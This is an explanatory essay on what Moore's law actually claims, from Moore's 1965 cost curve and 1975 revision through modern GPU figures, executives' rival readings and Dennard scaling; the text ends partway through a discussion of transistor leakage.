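# Is Moore's law only about transistor counts, and what happens to computing if transistors stop shrinking?

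## Background: transistors, chips and the quantities that can grow

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, first described the trend in 1965. A chart in Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) shows that the count has doubled roughly every two years since about 1970. For most of that time, manufacturers fitted in more transistors mainly by making each one smaller. Transistors are made of atoms, so they can't keep shrinking forever. Many people think the shrinking is about to end, and that progress in computing as a whole will end with it.

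*The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin's 2023 essay on what the end of Moore's law would do to artificial intelligence, gave two physical reasons to expect less than a decade of further shrinking. A transistor whose gate, the part that controls it, is shorter than about 4 or 5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) would switch at random from heat alone, at least in silicon. Light also cannot draw features much smaller than its wavelength. In one of Constantin's scenarios, chip speeds stop growing by 2030. In another, where slow memory is the limit, GPT-5 arrives in 2040. OpenAI released a model of that name in 2025. A product name doesn't measure computing power, but the missed date is a reason for caution about forecasting computers from facts about their components, because several steps lie between the two.

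In December 2025, Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that "the physical reality of computation" stands in the way of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A week later, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presented a reply by Dan Fu, one of the company's vice-presidents, who argued that software leaves much of the capacity of existing chips unused and that fitting the two more closely together would bring the next tenfold gain. Even if Fu is right, that gain would not come from smaller transistors. A chip's peak performance is different from the performance programs get out of it, and much of the dispute over Moore's law comes from confusing such quantities.

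### From switch to chip

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch whose gate voltage controls whether current can pass between two other terminals. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, a circuit whose output depends on its inputs. For example, the output of one kind of gate is on only if both inputs are on. Engineers combine logic gates into circuits that add or multiply two numbers. A processor chip holds many of these circuits, along with fast memory that is also made of transistors.

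Factories print transistors all at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 12 inches across. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the material beneath. The factory repeats this for layer after layer, with the transistors at the bottom and their wiring above. It then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies, tests them, and mounts the working ones in packages that protect them and connect them to outside circuits.

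The size of a die is limited by the printing process and by defects. The largest area the printing machine can expose in a single step, called the reticle limit, is 858 mm² according to Tom's Hardware. A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, assumes that between 40% and 70% of dies of about 800 mm² are usable, most likely 60%. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and the yield (the usable share) is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 60% yield at 800 mm² then implies about one defect per 16 cm². At the same defect rate, 77% of 400 mm² dies would be usable, but only 36% of 1,600 mm² dies, which would also exceed the reticle limit. Doubling the area from 800 mm² would more than triple the cost of each usable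 die.

Designers reduce this problem by including spare parts. The full design of the H100, a chip that the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022, has 144 processor blocks, but the main version is sold with 132 of them working. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Hopper H100 GPU With 80 Billion Transistors* had predicted a version like this, because requiring fully working dies would have meant very low yields. The other remedy is to put several dies in one package, but when a package fails its test, the good dies and memory inside it are wasted.

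Three overlapping kinds of chip matter here. A central processing unit (CPU) has a modest number of complex cores and runs almost any program, largely one instruction after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Designers first built GPUs for images, but the same layout suits multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), the core operation in AI (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). An AI accelerator is any chip designed chiefly for AI work. Examples are Google's Tensor Processing Unit and, in practice, NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs, which since 2017 have included "tensor cores", circuits that multiply small matrices directly.

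### Seven quantities and one chip

Popular accounts of Moore's law tend to confuse different quantities. *Moore's law*, a page for general readers from the Belgian chip research centre imec, says that doubling the transistors makes computers "twice as powerful and also a lot less expensive", which joins a count to a speed and a price. Our World in Data introduces its chart of transistor counts as a chart of density. This confusion did little harm while all the quantities improved together, but it is a serious problem for someone asking what happens when one of them stops improving.

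NVIDIA's B200 is a good example because outsiders have estimated its costs as well as its speed. NVIDIA has since described its successor, Rubin, with 336 billion transistors.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value for the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | Transistors in the package | 208 billion, on two dies |
| Transistor density | Transistors per mm² of chip area | About 130 million |
| Cost per transistor | Cost of the working dies divided by their transistors | About $4.30 per billion |
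| Clock speed | Cycles per second | 1.98 billion (1.98 GHz) |
| Computing performance | Peak operations per second, 16-bit numbers | 2.25 quadrillion (2.25 petaFLOPS) |
| Performance per watt | The same, divided by the chip's power rating | 2.25 trillion per watt |
| Price-performance | The same, divided by the selling price | 56–75 billion per dollar |

NVIDIA's own count of 208 billion transistors covers both of the B200's dies, which software treats as a single device (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*). The H100 had 80 billion on one die, so the count rose 2.6-fold in a generation, mostly because NVIDIA added a second die. Density rose much less, by an estimated 23% to 32%. NVIDIA has not published the size of the B200's dies, but AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* puts each at somewhat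 over 800 mm². The density is 130 million transistors per mm² if each die is 800 mm², and 121 million if each is at the reticle limit of 858 mm², against 98 million for the H100. Tom's Hardware expected the manufacturing process to bring no major improvement in density. Density also depends on the chip's layout, and part of the gain may well come from a tighter one.

The cost figures come from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which puts the two dies at $900. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A wafer costs about $17,000 by Epoch AI's estimate and has room for some 64 dies of this size. If 60% of them work, each good one costs about $440, or $880 for two. The rest of the $6,400 is mostly memory ($2,900), packaging ($1,100) and losses from failed packages (about $1,000). Halving the cost per transistor would therefore make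 the B200 only about 7% cheaper to produce. Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000, most of which is NVIDIA's margin, so price-performance can also change for reasons unrelated to transistors, such as a memory shortage or a new competitor.

The clock speed of 1.98 GHz comes from a minor source, HMC Tech's *NVIDIA B200 vs NVIDIA GB200 Full Specs*, but it fits the other figures. The chip has 148 processor blocks with 128 ordinary arithmetic units each, or 18,944 units. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so at 1.98 GHz the chip can do 75 trillion operations per second. That is an eighth of the 600 trillion that NVIDIA evidently means for its eight-chip board (the datasheet gives the unit as "PFLOPS", which is a thousand times too large). The far larger figure in the table is for the tensor cores, which run at a similar clock speed but do many more operations per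 cycle.

Performance is the easiest quantity to misrepresent, because it depends on the number format, meaning how many bits are used for each value. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The B200 reaches 2.25 petaFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second) with 16-bit numbers, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives 4.5 for 8-bit and 9 for 4-bit numbers. Advertised figures are often double these because they assume "sparsity", in which the hardware skips zeros when at least two of every four values are zero. On the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need, the B200 reaches only about 0.037 petaFLOPS. The 4-bit figure with sparsity is nearly 500 times higher than this for the same transistors, so a growth rate means little if the format changes along the way.

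All of these figures are theoretical peaks. Del Sozzo and colleagues use peaks because they allow comparison across many years, but grant that real programs may not reach them. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that a B200 trained a small language model 1.55 times as fast as NVIDIA's earlier H200, although its 16-bit peak is about 2.25 times as high. NVIDIA rates the B200 at up to 1,000 watts, but SemiAnalysis estimates roughly 1,700 watts all-in. Using the higher figure lowers peak performance per watt from 2.25 trillion to about 1.3 trillion operations per second.

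### What a process node name means

Chip makers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, after a length, such as "7 nm", "5 nm" or "3 nm". These names once matched a real dimension of the transistor, but they no longer do. NVIDIA (2022) lists 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm² for the A100, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made on its "7 nm" process, and 80 billion on 814 mm² for its successor, the H100, made on the "4N" process. Density rose by half between the two chips, but it would have tripled if 7 and 4 were real lengths, because each transistor would have taken up about a third of its former area.

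The label "4N" is itself elastic. According to *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, it denotes an updated version of TSMC's 5 nm technology with a very modest gain in density, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists the chip under both "4N" and "5 nm". Even a real step from 7 to 5 would nearly double the density. (Whole-chip density is an imperfect test of a process, since some parts of a chip shrink less readily than others.)

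Process names like "3 nm" are not measurements, so the common shortcut of counting them down to zero can't show when shrinking must stop. Constantin's essay describes "3 nm" chips as already on the market and correctly places the 4 to 5 nm limit on gate length several years ahead. Both statements can be true only because no gate in a "3 nm" chip is 3 nm long. Within one manufacturer's range, a smaller number does indicate a later process, usually with some improvement in density, speed or power use, but the size of the improvement has to be measured.

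### The arithmetic of growth

Writers describe hardware growth sometimes as a doubling time and sometimes as a yearly percentage. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(1/T). For a doubling time of two years, the factor is 2^(1/2), or 1.414, which means 41% growth a year. A yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, gives a doubling time of T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit performance of the best NVIDIA chips grew 41.2% a year, so it doubled about every two years.

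| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5 years | 59% | 102-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 10-fold |
| 5 years | 15% | 4-fold |

The usual mistake in converting a doubling time to an annual growth rate is to divide 100% by the number of years, which makes a two-year doubling 50% a year. Compounding at that rate for a decade gives a 58-fold gain instead of the correct 32-fold.

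When several causes of improvement multiply together, their rates in doublings per year add. Suppose rising density alone would double performance every two years, and better design alone would double it every four. Together they give half a doubling plus a quarter of a doubling each year, so performance doubles every 1.33 years. If density then stops rising, performance still doubles every four years, a third of the earlier rate. Whether computers would follow this pattern depends on how large the other causes are and how long they can last.

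Dividing a past gain among its causes takes logarithms, because their factors multiply. Suppose performance rose 100-fold, from a factor of 10 due to more transistors, 5 due to better design and 2 due to a shorter number format. The share of each cause is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total. In base 10 the logarithms are 1, 0.70 and 0.30, which sum to 2, so more transistors account for 50% of the gain, design for 35% and the format for 15%. The transistors' combined share would still be 50% if someone listed the factor of 10 as two separate causes of 5 and 2. Their share of the plain sum (10 + 5 + 2 = 17) is 59%, but it would change with that split.

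NVIDIA published a breakdown of this kind for the H100, whose peak it put at about six times the A100's. The company credited 22% more processor blocks, a doubling of the work each block does per cycle, another doubling from moving to 8-bit numbers, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. The product is 6.3. On a logarithmic scale, the extra blocks account for 11% of the gain, the clock for 14%, and the two doublings for 37.5% each. Transistors probably contributed more than the 11%, because blocks that do twice the work per cycle probably needed many more of them. Part of the gain credited to design therefore depended on a denser chip. Logarithms divide a gain correctly among the listed causes, but they cannot show whether those causes were independent.

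## Deciding which claim "Moore's law" makes

People who argue that computers will stop improving once transistors stop shrinking usually rely on Moore's law. They reason that the law will end when shrinking does, and that progress will end with it. Whether this follows depends on what "Moore's law" means. Engineers, executives and journalists have used the name for claims about size, number, speed and price, and one of these claims can stop being true decades before another.

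A testable version of Moore's law must specify what to count, per what unit (a chip, a square millimetre, a dollar), on which chips, and how quickly the number doubles. Moore specified all four in 1965. Ten years later he changed both the choice of chips and the rate.

### The cost curve of 1965

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Moore, who ran research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the industry's next ten years. Integrated circuits, several components made together on one piece of silicon, were expensive, and the armed forces were almost the only buyers. Moore recalled in 2005 that he had wanted to persuade customers that these circuits would become the cheap way to make electronics (transcribed in Microprocessor Report, 2005).

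In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore started from the cost per component. A simple circuit's silicon and package cost about the same however many components they hold, so the cost per component is nearly inversely proportional to the number of components. But a circuit with more components is more likely to contain a faulty one, and past some number the share of working circuits falls so fast that the cost per component rises. Moore estimated that in 1965 this cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit.

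The yield formula from the background section produces a curve of this shape. Suppose making a circuit costs a fixed amount K, and the share of circuits that work is e^(−N/M), where N is the number of components and M is a constant that depends on the manufacturing technology. The cost per working component is then (K/N) × e^(N/M), which is lowest when N equals M. If M is 50, a component on a 10-component circuit costs 2.2 times the minimum, and one on a 200-component circuit costs 5 times the minimum. If M doubles, the circuit with the lowest cost per component has twice as many components, and each costs half as much. Manufacturers can raise M by removing defects or by making components smaller, since a smaller component is less likely to sit on a defect.

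This simplifies Moore's hand-drawn estimates, but it shows why his original claim involves both a count and a cost. Moore forecast the number of components per circuit at which each component costs the least, which can be far below the largest number a factory could fit.

The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about ten in 1962. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965. He added that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

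Moore's numbers don't quite fit together. Tom Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report (2004) that 50 components doubling every year would become 1,600 by 1970 and 51,200 by 1975, not 1,000 and 65,000. Tuomi's explanation in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, which is probably right, is that Moore combined two arguments. He took the 1,000 from the cost curves and the 65,000 from a separate graph of actual chips, which began with one component in 1959 and doubled yearly, reaching 65,536 after 16 doublings. The cost curves alone imply slower growth. Going from 50 to 1,000 in five years is a doubling every 14 months, which would give only 20,000 components in 1975. The yearly doubling is therefore based on a graph with five points, and Moore later said that he had not expected it to be very precise.

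Moore's forecast of 65,000 components on a chip neither predicts nor relies on faster circuits. In a separate passage about heat, he noted that a smaller circuit could run faster for the same power per unit area, which anticipates Dennard scaling.

By Moore's own reckoning, the first version of his law didn't depend on shrinking transistors either. He calculated that with the tolerances manufacturers already used, components could sit two thousandths of an inch apart, or a quarter of a million to the square inch. A circuit of 65,000 would therefore need about a quarter of a square inch. The main remaining problem was the yield of such a large circuit, which he thought needed only engineering effort to improve.

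Moore's "components" included resistors, capacitors and diodes as well as transistors. Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, notes in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that many early circuits had more resistors than transistors. The transistor count became the natural measure only after circuit designs changed.

### The 1975 revision

By 1975 the count had roughly followed the forecast, and Moore (1975) tried to explain why in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He measured how much chips had grown in area since 1959 and how much finer their lines had become. Multiplied together, these changes accounted for a 640-fold increase in the count, leaving a further factor of about 100 to explain. Moore attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better layouts and new kinds of circuit that left less of the chip's surface unused.

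| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | 100 | 6.6 | 42% |
| All together | 64,000 | 16.0 | 100% |

The shares come from the logarithms of Moore's factors. Moore calculated cleverness as what remained after the other factors, so any error in the total changes it. Tuomi found that the last chip on Moore's graph, a memory chip with 16,384 bits, is at about 32,000 components, not 64,000. Correcting this cuts cleverness to a factor of 50 and raises the share of finer lines to 33%. Tuomi also notes that lines had narrowed to about a fifth of their 1961 width, which suggests a 25-fold gain in density rather than the 32-fold gain from Moore's fitted trend. With both corrections, the share of finer lines is 31% again. On all these figures, shrinking accounts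 for about a third of the growth in the period that made Moore's law famous.

The memory chip at the end of Moore's graph was a charge-coupled device (CCD), in which the active parts lie side by side with almost no wasted space. He concluded that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so his second forecast was that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

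Moore got the timing of the slowdown wrong because he knew Intel was preparing larger CCD memories and expected them to sustain yearly doubling for a few more years. But particles from radioactive traces in the packaging corrupted the stored bits, and the new memories never reached the market. Growth slowed at once, as Moore recounted in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995).

The analysis behind the forecast was more accurate than the forecast itself. If chip area and line width kept improving at their old rates and cleverness added nothing, the count would double 9.3 times every 16 years, or once every 20.6 months. In 1995 Moore said this was the line he should have drawn. In 2005 he put the actual pace since 1975 at about 21 months.

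That agreement is partly luck, because the measured pace depends on which chips are included. According to Mack, memory chips doubled about every 18 months, while processors and other logic chips took about two years. From the 32,000 components of the 1975 memory chip to the 592 million transistors of Intel's largest processor in 2004, the count doubled every 24.5 months on average. But shrinking did become more important after 1975. With no further gains from cleverness, it supplied 5 of the 9.3 doublings, which may be why many people now treat shrinking and Moore's law as the same thing.

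The revision also changed the subject from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones. Moore defended this in 1995 by arguing that costs rise steeply beyond the cheapest size, so the most complex chip on sale could never be far past it. That is reasonable for the upper limit, but we can infer little from it about ordinary chips. Tuomi points out that on a graph Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's chips fell between ten and a thousand times below the line. Other people soon dropped the restriction to complex chips. Moore's label for the 1975 graph specifies "complex integrated circuits", but when Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in *Science* in 1977, its label was "circuit complexity versus time of introduction", as if every chip were on the curve.

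### How the other readings arose

Carver Mead, a Caltech professor and friend of Moore's, coined the name "Moore's law" in the 1970s, about a decade after the forecast. The 1965 article never uses the word "law" or states one in a single sentence, so people who wanted to quote it had to write their own version. Halfhill objects that the usual short version, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every so many months, omits the link between transistor count and cost.

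The best-known variant, a doubling every 18 months, seems to have begun as a marketing claim about processor speed. Dave House, a former Intel manager who hosted the 2005 event, said that a doubling of transistors every two years "wasn't very useful in selling microprocessors". The performance of Intel's processors doubled about every 18 months, so the company promoted that number, and people then applied it to transistors. House said he had always called the 18-month figure a corollary, and Moore, who was also on stage, agreed with his account. A year earlier, Halfhill had instead suggested that people simply split the difference between 12 and 24 months. House's account deserves more weight because it is first-hand. However, it doesn't fully fit Tuomi's chronology, which dates the 18-month claim about transistors to the 1980s and the one about processor power to the start of the 1990s,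 so it remains unclear which came first.

Confusing the two rates produces large errors over long periods. Halfhill started from 50 components in 1965 and projected the count to 2004 using three doubling periods. Doubling every 24 months gives 37 million transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 12 months 27.4 trillion. Intel's 2004 processors had between 125 million and 592 million. Someone who applies House's 18-month performance figure to transistor counts will therefore wrongly conclude that Moore's law failed long ago.

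According to Tuomi, Moore's law came to include price in the 1990s, when it became a claim about how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. *Be Absolute For Death*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, gives a typical version in which computers double in power at the same price, or halve in price at the same power, every 18 months. This version describes price-performance, which depends on much besides transistors.

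The claim that transistors keep getting cheaper is narrower and closer to the original. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". This claim can fail while transistors are still shrinking. Mack estimated in 2015 that over the previous decade, the cost of making a square centimetre of finished chip had risen about 10% a year while the area of each transistor had fallen about 25%. Each transistor was therefore still getting about 17% cheaper every year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If the cost per area had risen by more than 33% a year, transistors would have become more expensive as they shrank. Moore was already worried about rising costs in 1995. A typical machine for making chips had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and he expected money to limit progress as much as physics did.

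Chip makers also came to treat the curve as a target. Moore explained in 2005 that each new generation of manufacturing made chips cheaper and better, so a company that fell a generation behind was worse off on both cost and performance. In the early 1980s, for instance, Japanese companies brought out 64-kilobit memory chips well before most of their American rivals and took the market. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Mack agrees, but Tuomi denies that the law drove anything and credits the industry's unusual economic conditions. Moore himself wasn't sure that the industry would have looked very different without his graph. The competitive pressure he described would exist without the law, so the evidence that the law itself set the pace is weak.

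Chipmakers can also fall behind a target without reaching a physical limit. Fortune (2015) reported that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said advances were arriving closer to every two and a half years than every two. Doubling every two and a half years instead of every two reduces ten years of growth from 32-fold to 16-fold.

Other proposals go further from the original. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, suggested in 2021 that the law should describe a doubling of performance per unit of energy every two years, according to Invest-NL (2025), a Dutch public investment fund. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the trend backwards to machines older than the chip. Moore remarked in 1995 that the name already covered almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph.

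### Whether the original wording should decide

Halfhill's strict position is that Moore's law concerns only the number of components on affordable chips, and this reading has held up well. When he wrote in 2004, Intel had just retreated from ever higher clock speeds, and commentators who read the law as a claim about clock speed were announcing its end. Halfhill replied that processors with several cores would keep adding components, and they did. Intel's largest processor of 2004 had 592 million transistors, and NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on one die, a doubling about every two and a half years.

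Moore's law has no single original version to apply strictly. The 1965 forecast covered only the ten years to 1975, and the revised one applies to a different set of chips. Checking the 1965 version today would require a manufacturer's cost curves, which outsiders rarely see, and hardly anyone who now says "Moore's law" means the component count at minimum cost.

The broad position is that a phrase means whatever people use it to mean. Moore was relaxed about this. He told the 2005 audience that he was happy to take credit for every use of his name, and in an interview with IEEE Spectrum (2015) he said that it wasn't really a law at all, just an observation and a projection. Tuomi's objection is that such a flexible phrase lets its defenders choose the data afterwards, and on this he is right. If a slowdown in density can always be answered with a gain in speed, nothing could count as a failure.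 (Tuomi also concludes that the law "never was valid", which seems too harsh for the count of components. On his own figures, the 1965 forecast was wrong by a factor of two after a thousandfold extrapolation.)

The broad position correctly describes how people use the term "Moore's law", but the term's meaning still has to stay the same throughout an argument. It changes in the argument that progress in computing will end when transistors stop shrinking. In the first step, Moore's law is a claim about the size of transistors, and in the last, it is a claim about how much computing people can buy. Each step can be true under its own meaning of the term while the conclusion is false.

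Within a few lines, Fortune (2024) treats Moore's law first as a claim about transistor counts and then as one about performance. It states that the law is strictly no longer valid, because the number of transistors on a chip isn't doubling every two years, but also that companies "went around" it with better software and specialized chips. Better software adds no transistors, so it gets around the problem only for people who wanted performance.

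### "Dead" and "alive" in 2022

Two chief executives made the same confusion public in September 2022. NVIDIA had just announced the RTX 4090, a graphics card priced at $1,599. Windows Central's *Nvidia CEO declares Moore's Law dead following high-priced RTX 4090 launch* reports that when reporters asked about the price, Jensen Huang, who runs the company, answered that Moore's law was dead. In the fullest version of his answer, in Slashdot's *'Moore's Law Is Dead,' Says Nvidia CEO*, Huang said it was no longer possible to deliver twice the performance at the same cost, or the same performance at half the cost, every year and a half. He was using the price-performance reading of Moore's law, with House's 18-month period.

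His reason was that silicon wafers had become far more expensive, as Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing 'of the past', says Nvidia CEO* reported. But NVIDIA also claimed that the new card ran one game, Microsoft Flight Simulator, two to four times as fast as the card it replaced, which had gone on sale two years earlier for 7% less. That is 1.9 to 3.7 times the performance per dollar, or a doubling every 13 to 27 months. The 18-month pace that Huang had said was over falls inside this range. One game chosen by the seller is weak evidence, and so is Huang's statement, because he had prices to justify.

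Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, was instead counting transistors per package. In August, at the Hot Chips engineering conference, Gelsinger (2022) had shown a slide headed "Moore's Law Alive and Well", which plotted that count rising from 100 billion to a hoped-for 1 trillion in 2030. He used the phrase again days after Huang's remark, according to TechPowerUp's *Moore's Law Alive and Well, We Will Exhaust the Periodic Table* (2022). A package can hold several dies, like the two in NVIDIA's B200, so the count can rise even if transistors stay the same size.

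Gelsinger supported the change of unit by quoting Moore's 1965 article, in which Moore suggested that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller functions, "separately packaged and interconnected". The quotation is genuine, but it comes after the forecast and describes an alternative to very large circuits. Moore's forecast of 65,000 components was for a single piece of silicon.

Gelsinger could present Moore's law as alive only by counting transistors in a larger unit and accepting a slower rate of doubling. His target was a tenfold rise in eight years, which is a doubling every 2.4 years. Doubling every two years would have given 1.6 trillion transistors by 2030 instead of 1 trillion.

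Both men could have been right, since a package can gain transistors quickly while computing per dollar improves slowly. Mark Papermaster, the chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD, held a version of both views later that year. TechPowerUp reported that he expected Moore's law to last another six to eight years, but no longer expected density to double every 18 to 24 months at the same cost. Even after the meanings are separated, Huang and Gelsinger disagree about cost. Huang said that chip prices were no longer falling. Intel's definition allows only a minimal rise in cost, and Gelsinger's slide gives no price for the trillion transistors.

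In January 2025 Huang again compared NVIDIA's progress with the law. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law* quotes him as saying that NVIDIA's systems were progressing "way faster than Moore's Law", with a thousandfold improvement in ten years. The article describes the law as a doubling of density every year, which also comes to about a thousandfold in ten years, so by that version NVIDIA had only kept pace. Doubling every two years gives 32-fold, which NVIDIA had far exceeded. In both cases, the comparison is between the performance of whole systems and the number of transistors in a given area.

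The newest redefinition of Moore's law is about density. In the 2026 roadmap of the research centre imec, the spacing between transistor gates stops shrinking for several generations, but the area of a standard cell, a small ready-made block of logic, keeps falling, largely because engineers stack transistors on top of each other. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* concludes that this redefines Moore's law and proves that it is still here. The roadmap can't prove that, because it is only a plan. The redefinition is also milder than it sounds. In his 1975 breakdown, Moore counted fitting more components into the same area without finer lines as cleverness, which at that time contributed more than shrinking did. Imec proposes to rely on it again. Imec's own *Is Moore's law dead?* says that the traditional interpretation may be slowing down. It also notes that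 smaller chips are no longer always cheaper, so Moore's law as a claim about cost could fail even if the roadmap succeeds.

### What would refute each reading

Anyone who hears that Moore's law is over can ask which row of this table the speaker has data for. Growth of 41% a year corresponds to doubling every two years, and 59% a year to doubling every 18 months.

| Reading | Data that would refute it | What its failure would imply |
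|---|---|---|
| Transistors keep getting smaller | Gate and wire spacings that stay flat for several generations | End of shrinking; density may still rise by stacking |
| The cheapest chip size keeps growing (Moore, 1965) | Manufacturers' cost curves whose minimum stops moving | Larger chips cost more per transistor, so designers have reason to use several small dies |
| The count on the most complex die doubles every two years (Moore, 1975) | Record counts per die that grow well below 41% a year for a decade | Single dies gain transistors more slowly; packages can still gain them by adding dies |
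| Density keeps rising (imec's roadmap) | Transistors per mm² that stay flat across new processes | End of density growth; more transistors require more silicon |
| Twice the transistors cost little more (Intel's definition) | Cost per working transistor that levels off or rises | End of falling cost; more transistors mean a larger bill, even if each is smaller |
| The count per package keeps rising (Gelsinger) | Record counts per package that level off | Heat, yield or price limits the joining of dies, whatever the size of a transistor |
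| Processor performance doubles every 18 months (House) | The same programs gaining well below 59% a year on new processors | Programs speed up more slowly; transistor counts may still be rising |
| Computing per dollar doubles every 18 months (Huang) | Price-performance, in a fixed number format, growing well below 59% a year | More computing requires more spending; the cause may be a seller's margin |
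| Performance per unit of energy doubles every two years (Liu) | Operations per joule on fixed work growing well below 41% a year | Power supply and cooling restrict growth sooner |
| The industry works to a two-year timetable | Companies that plan their new generations further apart | Plans have changed, for reasons that may be financial |

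## Tracing how more transistors became faster computers

For about thirty years transistor counts and computer speeds rose together, which is why so few people objected when House's 18-month figure for speed came to be used for transistor counts. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors and a clock speed of 740 kHz, according to González's *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018). By 2002 clock speeds had reached 3 GHz, about 4,000 times that of the 4004.

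Smaller transistors switch faster, which lets a chip run at a higher clock speed, and more of them fit on a chip, which lets designers do more in each clock cycle. Hennessy (2020), a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, puts the gain from handling longer numbers at about 4-fold, from working on several instructions at once at 10- to 20-fold, and from putting up to 32 cores on a chip at 32-fold. Clock speeds rose more than 1,000-fold, from 3 MHz to 4 GHz. This was the largest of these gains, but clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, while transistors were still shrinking.

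### Dennard scaling

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), a paper from IBM, explains how shrinking a transistor changes its speed and power, which Moore had only touched on in 1965. The Computer History Museum's *1974* traces similar ideas back to 1962 but credits this paper with giving Moore's law a scientific foundation.

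Dennard's recipe divides every dimension of a transistor by the same factor k, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. It also divides the voltages by k and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k. An electric field is voltage divided by distance, so the field inside the transistor stays the same, and electrons cross a shorter gap at the same speed as before. The rest follows in steps:

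- **Capacitance (C)** is the charge it takes to raise the gate's voltage by one volt. It is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
- **Delay** is the time it takes to charge the next gate, C·V/I, where V is the voltage and I the current. All three fall by k, so the delay also falls by k.
- **Frequency (f)** can rise by k, because each switch takes less time.
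- **Power per transistor (P)** is proportional to C·V²·f, since each switch uses energy proportional to C·V². It changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k².
- **Power per unit of area** stays constant. Each transistor uses 1/k² of the power, but k² times as many fit into the same area.

To test the rule, Dennard and colleagues built transistors with insulating layers 100 and 20 nanometres thick, so k was 5. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the current-voltage curves for the two sizes nearly coincided. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, and better measurements showed that electrons moved about 10% less easily in the smaller transistors.

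The paper also identified two exceptions to the rule. A thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross the shrunken wire as it took to cross the original, even though the transistors at each end are faster. A smaller transistor is also no better at switching off. Neither problem mattered much for processors in 1974.

The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of k for one manufacturing generation. At that value, the number of transistors in a given area rises 1.96-fold and clock speed rises 1.4-fold. Capacitance and voltage each fall to 71% of their old values, so the energy per switch falls to 36%. Power per transistor falls to 51%, which exactly offsets the increase in the number of transistors. A chip of the same size can therefore perform 2.74 times as many switches per second (1.96 × 1.4) without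 using more power or producing more heat.

Over five generations, that comes to 29 times as many transistors, a clock 5.4 times as fast, and 156 times as many switches per second from the same area and power.

Real chips followed the rule only loosely. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s to keep chips compatible with other equipment. Designers also used pipelining, which splits each instruction into shorter steps, as on an assembly line, to raise clock speeds faster than transistors sped up. According to the National Research Council, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Power per chip rose towards 130 watts, which the Council considered the limit for air cooling. By the time voltages stopped falling, air cooling could remove little more heat.

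### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches a certain voltage, the threshold. Below the threshold it should carry no current, but a few electrons always have enough heat energy to get across. This leakage rises about tenfold each time the threshold falls by 100 millivolts. The spread of electron energies depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking can't reduce it. Dennard and colleagues noted this in 1974. They considered running chips colder, but found this would upset the other relationships.

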